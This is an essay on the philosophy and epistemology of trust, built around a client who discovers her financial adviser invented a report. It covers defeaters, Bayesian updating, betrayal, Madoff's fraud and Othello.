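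Karen Jones thinks trust is mainly a matter of feeling. Cogley quotes her definition of trust as "an attitude of optimism that the good will and competence of another" will extend to the truster's dealings with them. The truster must also expect the trustee to be moved directly and favourably by the thought that she is counting on them. Jones compares trust to an emotion, partly because people tend to see those they trust in a good light.

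Emotions can outlast the beliefs that usually accompany them. A man who learns that his neighbour's dog has no teeth may still be frightened of it. If trust is such an emotion, the client's optimism about her adviser could outlast her belief in him. Jones also denies that evidence alone determines whether trust is rational, so the client's optimism would not be irrational simply because it lacked evidence. But Jones's definition requires the client to expect that her reliance will influence the adviser. That would be difficult, because in October he knew she was counting on him for an honest answer about the summer, and he lied. If she stops expecting this influence, she no longer trusts him on Jones's account either, even if she still feels optimistic.

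Cogley objects that Jones's view would allow people to trust someone to do something when they merely hope, and do not believe, that he will do it. He keeps most of her definition but replaces optimism with belief. His criticism relies on Jones's comparison between trust and hope, but optimism is usually stronger than hope. Someone can hope for sunshine on her wedding day without being optimistic about the weather. So Jones could agree that Elizabeth Edwards does not trust her husband when she merely hopes he will be faithful, and still deny that trust requires belief.

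Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust. In predictive trust, the truster relies on someone because she believes they will perform. In affective trust, she depends on them and expects it of them that they will respond to her dependence. In a passage Keren quotes, Faulkner says trust can even show "a wilful insensitivity to the evidence".

The client's predictive trust in the adviser's reports ends when she stops believing that they will be truthful. Her affective trust can't consist only in thinking that he ought to tell her the truth, because a client who has moved her savings and reported him to the regulator thinks that too, and she doesn't trust him. Affective trust must include something more, such as a readiness to presume that he will do as he ought. It can therefore outlast predictive trust only if the client can still presume this without believing it, and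 her trust is then closer to an appeal to the adviser's conscience than to a prediction.

### Acceptance

People can accept a proposition, in the sense of adopting a policy of treating it as true, without believing it. Karen Frost-Arnold thinks acceptance can be enough for trust. According to Keren, she holds that one person trusts another to do something if the first either believes or accepts that the second will do it. On this view, a client who stopped believing that her adviser would report truthfully could still trust him by accepting that he would and planning accordingly.

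Michael Bratman pointed out that acceptance can vary with context in a way that belief does not. The client might accept the adviser's figures when she estimates her tax, because she needs some number and can correct it later. She might refuse to accept the same figures an hour afterwards, when deciding whether she can afford to retire. If she believed the figures, she would believe them on both occasions. On Frost-Arnold's view, then, discovering the deception could end her trust for some purposes but not for others.

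This differs from Kearns's trust in his friend to drive in the suburbs but not in San Francisco. Driving in San Francisco was harder, and Kearns was unsure whether his friend could do it. The adviser's report is equally accurate whether the client needs it for her taxes or for planning her retirement, and only her purpose has changed.

Keren argues that acceptance cannot amount to trusting what a speaker says. Someone who merely accepts a claim might act on it in one setting and say in another that she has no idea whether it is true. A speaker who asked for her trust would not be satisfied with that. Faulkner once suggested that trusting a speaker might only involve accepting what they say, but he admitted that mere acceptance would arguably disappoint the speaker.

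After January, the adviser cannot fairly complain that his client merely accepts his figures, but that affects what she owes him, not whether she trusts him. Keren's objection still seems right. If a friend asked the client whether the figures were true, and she replied that she was only using them until something better came along, the friend would hardly conclude that she trusted the adviser.

### Therapeutic trust

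Parents sometimes lend the family car to a teenage daughter who has let them down before, half expecting her to do so again. They hope that trusting her will make her more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It seems to be trust without the belief that doxastic views require, since the parents need not think that she is trustworthy or that she will bring the car back on time.

Hieronymi can describe the parents as entrusting the car to their daughter. They trust her only as far as they are confident in her, and their other reasons for lending the car do not add to their trust. Hieronymi points out that people can feel distrusted when they know someone is relying on them in order to build trust. The daughter might resent the exercise if she thought her parents' doubts were unreasonable, but she might welcome the chance to prove herself if she knew she had given them reason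 to doubt her.

Morin-Martel (2026), in *Full-Blooded Trust as a Respectful Attitude*, also distinguishes such cases from trust that includes belief. On this account, full-blooded trust expresses esteem for the trustee, while therapeutic trust does not seem to. The parents may love their daughter and wish her well, but they are not complimenting her driving or her punctuality by lending her the car.

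In his handbook chapter *Trust and belief* (2020), Keren gives a different doxastic reply. He suggests that the parents do have beliefs about their daughter's trustworthiness, but weaker ones than usual. They believe that she is trustworthy to some degree and that trusting her will help her become more so. They can believe this while expecting her to bring the car back late on Saturday.

This reply preserves the claim that therapeutic trust involves a belief, but it makes trust much easier to continue after a deception. The client could stop believing that her adviser was trustworthy but still believe that he had some honesty and that her trust would strengthen it. On the weaker version of the doxastic view, her trust could then continue in a therapeutic form. It would end only if she concluded that he had no honesty to build on or that trusting him would not improve him.

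The client has less reason than the parents to expect improvement. Their daughter is still learning to be responsible, and they can let her practise with a car they can afford to have scratched. The adviser was a grown man with a professional duty to report truthfully. His client had already trusted him completely for months, and he had used that trust to deceive her.

### Several kinds of trust

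In *The Conditions of Trust*, Pope (2024) objects that standard accounts that try to give necessary and sufficient conditions for trust face counterexamples. The drama class and the borrowed car are the usual counterexamples to accounts that require belief in trustworthiness, while the dinner and Elizabeth Edwards cases are hard for accounts without that requirement to explain. One response is pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of trust and that philosophers have been describing different ones. A pluralist would say that losing the belief ends some kinds of trust but not others.

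Ordinary speech gives pluralism some support. Hieronymi notes that it just about makes sense to say that someone does not trust a friend to do something she is nevertheless trusting him to do. She explains this by contrasting her own purist notion of trust with a more liberal one, on which people trust to the extent that they risk betrayal. A woman who tells her most damaging secret to a known gossip because she has nobody else to tell trusts him a great deal in the liberal sense, but hardly at all in the purist sense.

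If the client leaves all her savings with the adviser while doubting every word he says, she trusts him a great deal in the liberal sense. She could trust him in this sense even while fully expecting him to cheat her. In the purist's sense, she stopped trusting him when she lost confidence in him.

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes another kind of trust, in which a person stops questioning whether something will do its job. People can trust objects this way, as well as other people. A climber who trusts his rope stops thinking about whether it will hold, and someone who trusts her online calendar goes to the appointments it lists without wondering whether they are right.

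The client had come to trust her adviser's reports in this way by the spring, when she stopped reading past the first paragraph. This kind of trust can end before the belief does. When the bank's letter arrived, she might have thought the bank had probably made a mistake and still believed her adviser was honest. But she had begun to question his report, so she no longer trusted it in Nguyen's sense. This trust could also return without the belief if she tired of checking and went back to skimming.

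Pluralism does not remove every disagreement. Someone who uses "trust" for both confident belief and a desperate gamble should be able to say what the two have in common, or the word will cover almost any kind of reliance on another person. The choice of meaning also matters to the adviser, who would misunderstand his client if she said she still trusted him and meant only that her money was still in his account.

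### Betrayal without trust

The client felt betrayed in January. If she stays with the adviser and he invents another report, she will probably feel betrayed again, even though she now doubts him. Holton counts the readiness to feel betrayed as part of trust, and Hieronymi treats vulnerability to betrayal as a test for it. Their accounts might seem to imply that a person who can still feel betrayed has some trust left.

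In a recent article in the journal *Episteme*, Eli Benjamin Israel of Temple University rejects Holton's claim. He thinks that trust is a belief that someone will follow the norms of a relationship, which can be as close as a marriage or as distant as a bank's relationship with its customers. When the trustee breaks those norms, trust directly requires the truster only to reassess whether he is trustworthy. Israel compares her to a scientist whose data refute her hypothesis. The scientist may be disappointed or angry, but her inquiry requires only that she revise her belief.

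Israel argues that trust need not involve readiness to feel betrayed. In one example, a bank's server fails, causing a customer's mortgage payment to bounce. The customer might reasonably doubt the bank's competence and move her account to another bank, but it would seem strange for her to feel betrayed.

This example is weaker than it looks, because a server failure involves no bad motive. In a talk abstract listed by the Australasian Association of Philosophy conference (AAP, 2026), the speaker observes that failures of motivation tend to provoke much stronger reactions than failures of competence, including resentment and a sense of betrayal. If the bank had invented its customers' balances, many of them would feel betrayed. People may also react to institutions much as they react to individuals. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's summary of their work, Pouryousefi and Tallant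 argue that people's anger at institutions, and their readiness to hold them morally responsible, imply that people trust institutions. Holton could therefore say that the customer was ready to feel betrayed, but that the server failure gave her no reason to.

Israel's cases of betrayal without trust are more convincing. He imagines a couple who have been married for decades and no longer love or trust each other, but stay together because they are afraid of starting again. The wife discovers that her husband has a girlfriend. She had stopped expecting him to be faithful long ago, but she could still reasonably feel deeply betrayed. He also cites Katherine Hawley's example of Judas. Jesus knew that Judas would betray him, so he could not have trusted Judas to be loyal, but Judas still betrayed him.

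Stout (2022), in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, takes the opposite view, that every betrayal is a breach of trust, though some breaches of trust are not betrayals. He treats trust as primarily a feature of behaviour, so he may be able to say that the wife still trusted her husband in some ways, because she went on sharing a home and a bank account with him. But that would be a thin kind of trust, and it does not explain why his having a girlfriend hurts her more than an overdrawn account would.

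Israel's explanation is that people whose trust has been broken assess two things, whether they can still rely on the person who broke it and what the breach reveals about that person's regard for the relationship. They feel betrayed in response to the second assessment. Suppose someone asks a friend to water her plants around three times, meaning three times a week, and the friend kills them by watering them three times a day. The owner may be angry about the plants, but once she learns of the misunderstanding she has little reason to feel betrayed. She would have more reason if the friend had drenched them to avoid further visits.

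Cogley also connects betrayal with relationships, describing it as the feeling that someone has ruptured or violated an important relationship. Unlike Israel, he uses this connection to define trust. On his account, a truster believes she is entitled to the trustee's good will, at least in some area of their dealings. A swindler who counts on his victim's good will does not trust her, because he knows he has no right to it.

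If Israel is right that betrayal depends on the relationship, the client cannot tell from her sense of betrayal whether or when her trust ended. Suppose she had grown suspicious in November and stopped believing in her adviser then. The bank's letter could not then have ended her belief, but she could still have felt betrayed when she read it, because he owed her truthful reports whether or not she trusted him. Or suppose faulty software had produced the July figures and the adviser had failed to check them. She might have stopped trusting his reports and taken her savings elsewhere without feeling betrayed.

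## How discovered deception defeats the belief

The client should stop trusting her adviser's reports once she has seen the bank's July records. It is less obvious how far her confidence in him should fall, given a year of good reports, or which of her other beliefs she should also give up.

Philosophers call information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief a defeater. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of someone who reaches for a bowl labelled "sugar" and finds that his coffee tastes of salt. Until then, the label justified his belief that the bowl contained sugar. The label is still there afterwards, but it no longer justifies the belief. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, contrasts this with losing a justification by forgetting it. The client has forgotten nothing and still has all twelve reports in a drawer.

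### Rebutting and undercutting

John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a belief is false, from undercutting defeaters, which show that the grounds for a belief do not support it. McGrath illustrates the difference with someone who reads on BuzzFeed that a public official persuaded a witness to lie under oath. If two major newspapers then independently report that the official did no such thing, their reports rebut the accusation. If the reader instead learns that BuzzFeed relied on one anonymous source with a personal interest in the story, the story is no longer a good reason to think the official guilty, but the reader has no new evidence that he is innocent.

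Pollock and Joseph Cruz gave more exact definitions, which McGrath simplifies. Suppose someone believes Q because she believes P. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that Q is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt or deny that P would be true only if Q were true. The client believes that the adviser is honest (Q) because the reports look good (P). A rebutting defeater would be a reason to think the adviser dishonest, and an undercutting defeater would be a reason to think the reports might look good even if he were dishonest.

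The invented July report defeats the client's belief in two ways. It is evidence that the adviser is dishonest, because honest advisers seldom send out invented reports. It also looked just as good as the other eleven, so a report can look good without coming from an honest adviser. McGrath accepts that one defeater can in principle work in both ways. How the discovery affects the client's other beliefs depends on what those beliefs are about.

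| The client's belief | Does the discovery rebut it? | Does the discovery undercut it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her savings grew in July | Yes, because the bank's records show a loss | Yes, because she believed it on the strength of an invented report |
| Her savings grew in May | Hardly, because the records cover only July | Yes, because she has only the adviser's report for May |
| The adviser is honest | Yes, because invented reports usually come from dishonest advisers | Yes, because she judged him by how his reports looked |

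Later evidence can reverse one effect without reversing the other. Suppose that a junior colleague confesses to inventing the July report and hiding this from the adviser. His confession would remove most of the evidence against the adviser, which makes it what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* calls a defeater-defeater. But the client would still know that false reports from that office can look exactly like true ones, so she could think the adviser honest again and still be right to have someone check what his office sends her.

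A defeater normally needs evidence to support it. On the usual view, if the client had begun to suspect the adviser in November for no reason, her belief in him would have remained justified. Tiozzo's *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters* defends the minority view that even an unjustified belief can defeat a justified one. This view has some merit, because a client who was convinced, however foolishly, that her adviser was a cheat could hardly go on reasonably believing his reports. But if she stopped believing in him for this reason, she would be relying on an unreasonable suspicion, and she would do better to drop the suspicion. In January she has the records as evidence, so her belief is defeated on either view.

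Defeat also matters to philosophers who think that trust is not a belief. Schechter argues in *Rational Defeat Beyond Belief* that evidence can rebut or undercut emotions and many other states of mind much as it does beliefs. If trust is a kind of optimism, as Karen Jones thinks, the discovery could make the client's optimism unreasonable even if she still felt it.

### Twelve good reports and an invented one

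We can use rough numbers to see how much each kind of defeat matters. Suppose the client starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the adviser is honest rather than a cheat, which is a probability of 0.90 that he is honest. She assumes that a monthly report will look good with probability 0.95 if he is honest and 0.6 if he is a cheat. By Bayes's theorem, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its probability if he is honest divided by its probability if he is a cheat.

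- Each good-looking report multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58, so twelve of them multiply the odds by about 248.
- By December the odds are about 9 × 248, or roughly 2,230 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.9996.
- An invented report turns up with a probability of 0.001 if he is honest and 0.2 if he is a cheat, so finding one divides the odds by 200.
- In January the odds are therefore about 11 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.92.

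A client who reasoned like this would know that the July report was made up and still be 92% confident that her adviser was honest. She would treat the discovery only as a rebutting defeater and weigh it against twelve good reports, including the made-up one.

Her mistake is to leave the value of the record unchanged. The factor of 248 depends on her assumption that a cheat's reports would look worse, and the July report did not. If she now concludes that a cheat could make all his reports look as good as an honest adviser's, each report multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the record is no evidence of his honesty. Her probability returns to 0.90, and an invented report then lowers it to about 0.04, as in the earlier calculation. The rebutting evidence alone lowered it only from 0.9996 to 0.92, and the rest of the fall comes from losing the record.

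### Allowing for skilled cheats from the beginning

This reasoning is also flawed, because the client assumes one thing about cheats in December and another in January. To be consistent, she has to allow for both kinds of cheat before the first report arrives. Suppose she gives probabilities of 0.90 to an honest adviser, 0.08 to a clumsy cheat and 0.02 to a skilled cheat. Their reports look good with probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.95, respectively. Each new probability in the table is the previous one multiplied by the probability of the evidence for that type of adviser, then divided by the total so that the three add up to 1.

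| | Honest | Clumsy cheat | Skilled cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Chance of twelve good-looking reports | 0.540 | 0.002 | 0.540 |
| Probability in December | 0.978 | 0.0004 | 0.022 |
| Chance that an invented report turns up | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability after the discovery | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

In December, the client's confidence is now lower, at about 0.98, because twelve good reports nearly rule out a clumsy cheat but are no evidence against a skilled one. After the discovery, her confidence falls to about 0.18. The record still helps the adviser a little, since without it she would be at 0.04, but a longer one would not have helped him more. She would still be at 0.18 after a hundred good reports and one invented one.

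In this version, the twelve reports multiply the odds of honesty by about 5, whether or not an invented report turns up. A client who had allowed for skilled cheats knew all along that the record was weak evidence. Undercutting matters most to a client who had not thought of skilled cheats. She learns in January that the reports, which she thought multiplied the odds by 248, multiply them by 5 at most. As with Leitgeb's stability test, the result depends heavily on which possibilities she distinguished beforehand.

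The result also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If she had thought that one adviser in 500, rather than one in 50, was a skilled cheat and that the other cheats were clumsy, she would end at 0.65 instead of 0.18. If invented reports turned up ten times as often with honest advisers, perhaps because their junior staff were badly supervised, she would end at 0.69. The result would change less if a skilled cheat's reports were slightly worse than honest ones, with a 0.90 chance of looking good instead of 0.95. She would then end at 0.29.

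The calculation also treats the reports as separate tests of the adviser. This overstates the evidence for his honesty, because someone who has produced one tidy report can easily produce eleven more in the same format. Under all these assumptions, the client's confidence that he is honest ends up well below the 0.98 she had in December, and too low for her to believe it outright.

### Beliefs held on the adviser's word

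By January the client believes many things because of the reports, such as that her savings did well in the spring and that she can retire at sixty-two. The discovery undercuts the beliefs that rest only on the adviser's word. If she also read in the newspaper that the funds she owns rose in the spring, she can still believe that they did.

The client may not have been relying on the newspaper before. In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner (2020) discusses the assurance theory, which says that a speaker's statement can give a hearer two reasons for belief. The hearer can treat the statement as evidence, like a thermometer reading, or she can accept the speaker's assurance, by which he takes responsibility for her believing something true. Faulkner thinks that a person who trusts a speaker relies on the assurance even when she has plenty of evidence of her own. If so, the client believed in the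 spring gains because her adviser told her about them. After January she can still believe in them because of the newspaper, and only the basis of her belief has changed.

Faulkner retells an example from Paul Grice that helps separate what the client can keep from what she can't. A man wants Mr X to know that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X. He can show Mr X a photograph of the two of them, or draw him a picture. Mr X could learn this from the photograph even if he found it lying about. To learn it from the drawing, he has to work out what the man means by it and take the man's word. The adviser's reports were like the drawing. If the adviser had enclosed the bank's own statements with them, the client could have gone on using the statements after January, provided he couldn't have altered them.

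Discovering the deception also undermines some beliefs about things the adviser never mentioned. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) describes scientific projects in which each team member has the evidence for one premise and nobody has the evidence for all of them. If one scientist turned out to have made up his data, the other premises would be as well supported as before, but the whole team would lose its justification for believing a conclusion that needed every premise. Similarly, the client's retirement plan depends on her pension, the value of her house and her savings. Only the figure for her savings came from the adviser, but without it she does not know whether she can retire.

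Kappel argues that trusting a source can mean being disposed to believe what it asserts without inferring it from anything else. This disposition can justify the resulting beliefs if the person is discriminating about sources and responds to defeaters. A client who kept believing every report after January would not meet this condition. Even if the February report were accurate, she would not be justified in believing it, because she would have believed an invented one just as readily.

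Finding all the affected beliefs is hard because people forget who told them things. Scott Sturgeon argues that a defeater undercuts a belief only in combination with a further belief about where that belief came from. In McGrath's version of his example, a milk taster thinks she judges milk by taste, though she goes entirely by smell. Someone misleadingly tells her that she is hallucinating smells. Sturgeon thinks she is still justified in believing that the milk is fine, since she does not realise that she has been relying on smell.

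McGrath disagrees with Sturgeon about beliefs inferred from other beliefs, but agrees that Pollock's account has a problem with beliefs that aren't inferred. The client inferred the adviser's honesty from his reports, so on McGrath's view the discovery undercuts that belief whether or not she thinks about where it came from. But she may have taken the belief about the spring gains from the page without inferring it. If Sturgeon is right about such beliefs, nothing undercuts it until she remembers, or at least suspects, that she read it in one of the adviser's reports. She will probably keep believing a few of his false figures for years unless she checks the reports in the drawer.

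Rereading the reports will not restore her confidence in them. Constantin argues in *Epistemic Defeat* that a defeater makes some of a person's beliefs incompatible, which prompts her to re-evaluate them, and that she then cannot justifiably return to the defeated belief. The client needs new evidence, which she can get by asking the bank for its records of the other eleven months. If the adviser's reports match those records, she has independent support for the figures. She has much less support for the adviser's honesty, since a dishonest adviser has no need to invent figures in months when the true ones are good.

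### Mistakes and deception

The bank's letter alone should have done much less damage to the client's trust than the July records. From the letter, she learned that the reported gain was wrong, but not why. Suppose that any adviser, honest or not, has a 0.05 probability of reporting a wrong figure at some point in the year because of a copying mistake. With the chance of an invented report added, the probability of a wrong figure is about 0.05 for an honest adviser and 0.25 for a cheat. The letter should therefore have lowered her probability that the adviser was honest from 0.98 to about 0.90, where it had been a year earlier. If the bank's records had then shown that the adviser had accidentally copied June's gain into the July report, her probability should have returned to 0.98.

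An adviser's mistake is evidence about his competence, and a bad enough mistake is a good reason to find another adviser. But it usually gives his client less reason than an invention would to doubt the rest of what he has told her. *Algorithms of Deception*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts random mistakes with processes that systematically create false beliefs. A careless adviser will sometimes report too much and sometimes too little, so his total for the year may be nearly right. A cheat who invents gains to cover losses is wrong in the same direction every time, so his errors accumulate in the total.

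The difference also affects what the client can do next. According to Faulkner, a speaker who does not know what he is talking about takes responsibility for the truth of what he says but cannot meet that responsibility, while a liar only pretends to take it. The client can show a careless adviser his mistake, ask him to go through the other months and give some weight to his answer. If the adviser made something up, she would need someone else to go through them.

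People often have to judge whether a surprising report is true, mistaken or deceptive before anyone can check it. Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, developed a probability model for such cases. In it, a report is stronger evidence of deception when a deceiver is more likely to give it falsely, compared with an honest source giving it by mistake. It also matters how likely the report was to be true in the first place.

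In their example, police are investigating whether a suspect is a mob hitman, and the prior probability that he is one is 10%. Two inspectors give separate reports, and there is a 10% chance that both work for the mob. Honest inspectors are right 95% of the time, while corrupt ones know the truth and always lie. If both inspectors say that he is the hitman, the probability that they are corrupt rises to about 52%, because honest inspectors would seldom both report something so unlikely. If both say that he isn't, the probability falls to about 1%. If they disagree, it falls to zero, because corrupt inspectors would have told the same lie.

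Pilditch and colleagues gave this problem to 180 people in the United Kingdom, who found it hard. When both inspectors gave the expected answer, participants became more suspicious of them instead of less. When the inspectors contradicted each other, participants still put the chance of corruption at about 25% on average. The crime was invented, and participants were given the probabilities and had no personal ties to the inspectors. The problem would be harder for a client, who has to guess the probabilities and may like her adviser.

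We can use the model to identify which reports she should have checked more closely. If investments like hers rose almost everywhere in March, an honest adviser would have reported a gain, so that report should have made her slightly less suspicious. The gain reported for July should have made her more suspicious if such investments fell almost everywhere that month, even though the report looked the same as March's.

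### Whether distrust should spread to other matters

A person can lose trust in someone on one subject and still trust them on others. In *Belief Revision and Trust*, Hunter (2014) builds this into a formal theory of belief revision, which describes how a person should fit new information into what they already believe. Many influential theories assume that the person accepts everything they hear. In Hunter's model, the person first decides how much of a statement to accept from its source.

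In Hunter's example, a doctor tells a patient who has trouble breathing that she has a throat infection, and adds that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. She may be sick or well, and the jewel may be a diamond or a fake, which makes four possibilities. She trusts the doctor to tell whether she is sick, but not whether the jewel is a diamond. Hunter represents this by grouping the possibilities that she does not trust the doctor to tell apart, so the two in which she is sick form one group and the two in which she is well form another.

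The patient had believed that she was well and that the diamond was real. The doctor's statement picks out a single possibility, that she is sick and the diamond is fake. She widens it to the whole group in which she is sick, and then chooses the member of that group that best fits what she believed before. She ends up believing that she is sick and the diamond is real, so she has accepted the diagnosis and ignored the remark about the jewel. (Hunter's example ranks all the possibilities she had rejected as equally plausible, which would really leave her undecided about the diamond. His result needs a ranking that preserves as many of her old beliefs as it can.)

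This works well for incompetence. Suppose the adviser had reported every loss truthfully but had turned out to be hopeless at choosing investments. The client could stop trusting his judgment of investments and still trust him to report what had happened to her money.

Hunter also allows trust to vary in strength, so when two sources contradict each other, the person accepts the one she trusts more on that point. If the client trusts the bank more than the adviser about July, she will believe that her savings fell. But the amount of trust is an input to the model, which has no rule for revising it. A client who followed it would correct the July figure but still trust the adviser as much as before about August. To work out how much less to trust him, she needs something like the probability calculation.

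Hunter says that dishonesty needs different treatment, because there is little reason to believe any part of a message from someone whose honesty is in doubt, but he does not model it. His model comes closest to representing dishonesty when it puts all the possibilities into a single group, so that the person learns nothing from the source, no matter what the source says.

This is too sweeping as a general rule. Corrupt inspectors who always lied would be useful, since anyone who knew about them could believe the opposite of what they said. Most cheats tell the truth when they have no reason to lie. The client could still believe her adviser if he told her that the lift in his building was broken. She might even believe him if he admitted that her savings had also fallen in August, because an adviser who lies to keep his clients gains nothing by inventing a loss. She should be more careful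 if he might have taken the money himself and needed a loss to account for it.

Distrust after a deception should therefore extend at least to everything the same motive could affect. If an adviser lied to keep a client, she should distrust his reports, his recommendations and what he says about his fees, which is nearly everything she hired him for. If she doesn't know why he lied, she cannot be sure what else he has reason to lie about.

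### Undercutting trust in a manipulator

Porter (2024) argues in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness* that when people have got many false beliefs from one manipulator, checking each claim will often fail, and it is better to undercut their trust in the manipulator. He draws on research suggesting that people judge trustworthiness by looking for ability, benevolence and integrity, and argues that manipulators can fake the evidence for all three.

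One of his main examples is Alex Jones, the American broadcaster behind InfoWars. Jones claimed that the US government had bombed its own troops with a weapon that turns people gay, and he told new listeners to search for the Pentagon's tests. Those who did would have found reputable news organisations reporting that the US military had once looked into developing such a weapon. The news organisations had not confirmed that anyone used it, but a listener could easily conclude that Jones had been right.

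Porter then imagines Beth, who trusts InfoWars and reads there that the organisers of the Grammy awards lied about Taylor Swift breaking records. When she later reads in a BBC article that Swift did break records, she keeps her belief and takes the contradiction as a reason to distrust the BBC. Porter suggests showing her instead that Jones lacks ability, benevolence or integrity, and thinks the last two may be easier to challenge. He admits that this would be very difficult, and that success might end her trust in Jones without leading her to the truth.

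The adviser's case gives his proposal some support. If the bank had merely corrected the July figure, the client might have gone on believing the other eleven reports. Even if the bank had corrected every report, one at a time, she could still have believed the next one. But learning that someone had invented the July report weakened her reasons for believing any of the reports.

But Porter's argument against fact-checking also counts against his alternative. If Beth distrusts the BBC for contradicting Jones about an award, she will surely distrust anyone who tells her that Jones doesn't care about his audience. The evidence that corrections fail is also mixed. Porter cites a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in which some corrections made people believe a false claim more strongly. But he also cites a 2017 study in which people, including Donald Trump's supporters, believed Trump's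 false campaign statements less after learning they were false.

Undercutting can itself work through checking facts. The client stopped trusting her adviser because she checked one report against records that she trusted independently of him. A similar check might work with Beth if it started from sources she already accepts. Jones had told his listeners to look up the Pentagon's tests, so a friend could read the articles with her and compare them with his claims. She would be checking a fact and also learning how Jones treats evidence, without having to take the friend's word for it.

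Undercutting removes support from true beliefs as well as false ones, and manipulators can use it against honest people. Porter mentions an internet forum whose first rule is not to be impressed by anyone's credentials. Following that rule would weaken readers' trust in a real expert as much as in a fraud. An accusation of dishonesty needs evidence like any other claim. If a rival adviser had told the client in December, without evidence, that her own adviser was a crook, she would have been right to give the claim little weight, even though it was true.

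## Cases in which a discovery ends trust, and cases in which it does not

Philosophers of trust argue from real frauds and hoaxes, a play by Shakespeare, and invented cases. In some of these, everyone agrees that trust should end. In others, trust ends although the trustee did nothing wrong, or people disagree about whether it should end.

### Madoff's investors

Bernard Madoff founded an investment firm in New York in 1960. Cogley uses his investors as an example of people who trusted someone both as a friend and as a financial adviser. They gave him complete control over what to buy and sell with their money. He told most of them that he bought shares in large American companies and used options to limit losses. In fact he put their money in a bank account and never invested it, according to the United States Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, in *Securities Investor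 Protection Corporation v. Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC*. When customers withdrew money, he paid them out of other customers' deposits. Federal agents arrested him in December 2008, and he pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 150 years in prison.

Madoff's firm sent its customers monthly statements listing trades that had never happened. *In re: Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC* (2011), an opinion of the Second Circuit appeals court, describes how staff waited until market prices were public and then chose favourable ones for each imaginary trade. The final statements showed customers owning nearly $64.8 billion. The only accurate entries were the cash that customers had paid in and taken out.

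The investors believed that Madoff was honest and that they owned shares, and the discovery rebutted both beliefs. It also destroyed their grounds for holding them. One ground was their account statements, which were invented. The other was that customers who asked for their money had received it. This was true, but the discovery undercut it as evidence by showing that the money came from other investors' deposits. Madoff's investors were therefore left with no uncertainty about either belief, unlike a client who discovers one invented report and still has to wonder about the other eleven.

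The courts then had to decide what customers could still claim. Some customers asked for the amounts on their last statements, arguing that they had legitimately expected the statements to be accurate. Irving Picard, whom a court had appointed to liquidate the firm, counted only deposits minus withdrawals. If a customer had deposited $1 million and withdrawn $400,000, he would have recognised a claim for $600,000, even if her last statement showed $2.5 million. Both courts agreed with him, partly for reasons of fairness, because every dollar paid for imaginary profits would have come from other victims' deposits. The theory of defeat would lead to the same result, since the courts kept the entries that bank records supported and discarded those that rested only on Madoff's word.

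In the appeal, nobody argued that any victim knew or should have known that the statements were false. But there were signs. Many of the supposed trades were priced outside the range in which the shares had sold that day, and the firm's auditor had three employees, one of them semi-retired. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), knew more than the customers did. Its Office of Inspector General found in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) that the SEC had received "more than ample information" about Madoff. The investors' belief could have lapsed years earlier if the regulator had acted or if an investor had compared a few trades with the published prices.

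### Othello

Othello trusts his officer Iago, who is plotting to ruin him, and his wife Desdemona, who is faithful to him. Iago persuades him that she is having an affair with Cassio, his lieutenant. Brenkman recounts in *Othello (I)* that Othello demands "ocular proof". The proof he gets is a handkerchief he had given Desdemona. *I nothing know* (2004), an article about Iago's wife Emilia, describes how she took it and lied to Desdemona about it. Iago leaves it in Cassio's lodgings. Othello also overhears Cassio joking about a mistress and wrongly thinks he means Desdemona. He kills her, and only afterwards learns from Emilia how Iago got the handkerchief.

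Othello's belief that Desdemona is trustworthy lapses even though it is true, and he keeps trusting the deceitful Iago almost until the end of the play. The handkerchief is a misleading defeater, which is evidence against a true belief. Such evidence can still remove a person's justification for the belief, as another customer's records would have done if the bank had sent them to the client by mistake.

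It is harder to say whether Othello was reasonable. Bradley (1905), in *Shakespearean Tragedy*, argues that Othello's confidence in Iago was misplaced but "no sign of stupidity". Other characters also call Iago honest. Desdemona gives Othello some real evidence against herself, too. When he asks for the handkerchief, she is frightened and says it is not lost, although she cannot find it.

Almost all of Othello's evidence came from Iago. Iago had planted the handkerchief and arranged the conversation with Cassio, so neither was an independent check on what he said. Othello had reason to ask more questions, and perhaps to stop taking his wife's fidelity for granted. But he had too little evidence to conclude that she was guilty, and killing her would have been unjustified even if she was.

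Karen Jones thinks her comparison of trust to an emotion explains why Othello misses the signs of Iago's plot. Cogley replies that an ordinary belief could have the same effect. He mentions the halo effect, in which a good general opinion of someone makes people see particular virtues in them, such as kindness in a person they find attractive. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Othello also trusted Desdemona and quickly lost faith in her. Because he trusted Iago, he did not suspect him and more readily believed his accusations against her.

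### Baier's test

Othello and Madoff's investors stop trusting someone because of what they think that person has done. A truster can also stop after learning why the trustee has behaved well. Under a test Baier proposes, a trust relationship is morally decent if it could continue without threats against the trustee and without the trustee hiding any abuse of the trust. She then makes the test more general. Each party relies on some quality in the other. If that quality would weaken once each knew what the other was relying on, the relationship is to that extent morally bad.

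*Baier's Hume* summarises the test of a trust relationship as whether it survives the "mutual awareness" of each party's reasons for relying on the other. Suppose a client relies on her adviser's professional pride. If he learns this, he will probably take more pride in his work, so her reliance passes the test. An adviser who cheats his client relies on her not checking. If she learns this, she will start to check, so the relationship fails the test.

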